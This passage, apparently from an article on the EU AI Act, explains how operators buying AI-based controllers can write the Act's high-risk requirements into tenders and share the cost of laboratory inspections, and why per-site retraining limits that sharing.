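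A small customer may lack the bargaining power to obtain any of this. But according to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines say that critical entities can demand compliance with the AI Act's high-risk requirements in their procurement documents. Any operator could copy those requirements into a tender and ask for the technical documentation, even if the Act doesn't cover its plant. Several buyers of the same controller could also share the cost of one laboratory inspection. If the vendor retrains the controller for each site, the shared inspection covers only the common base, and each buyer still has to check its own version.
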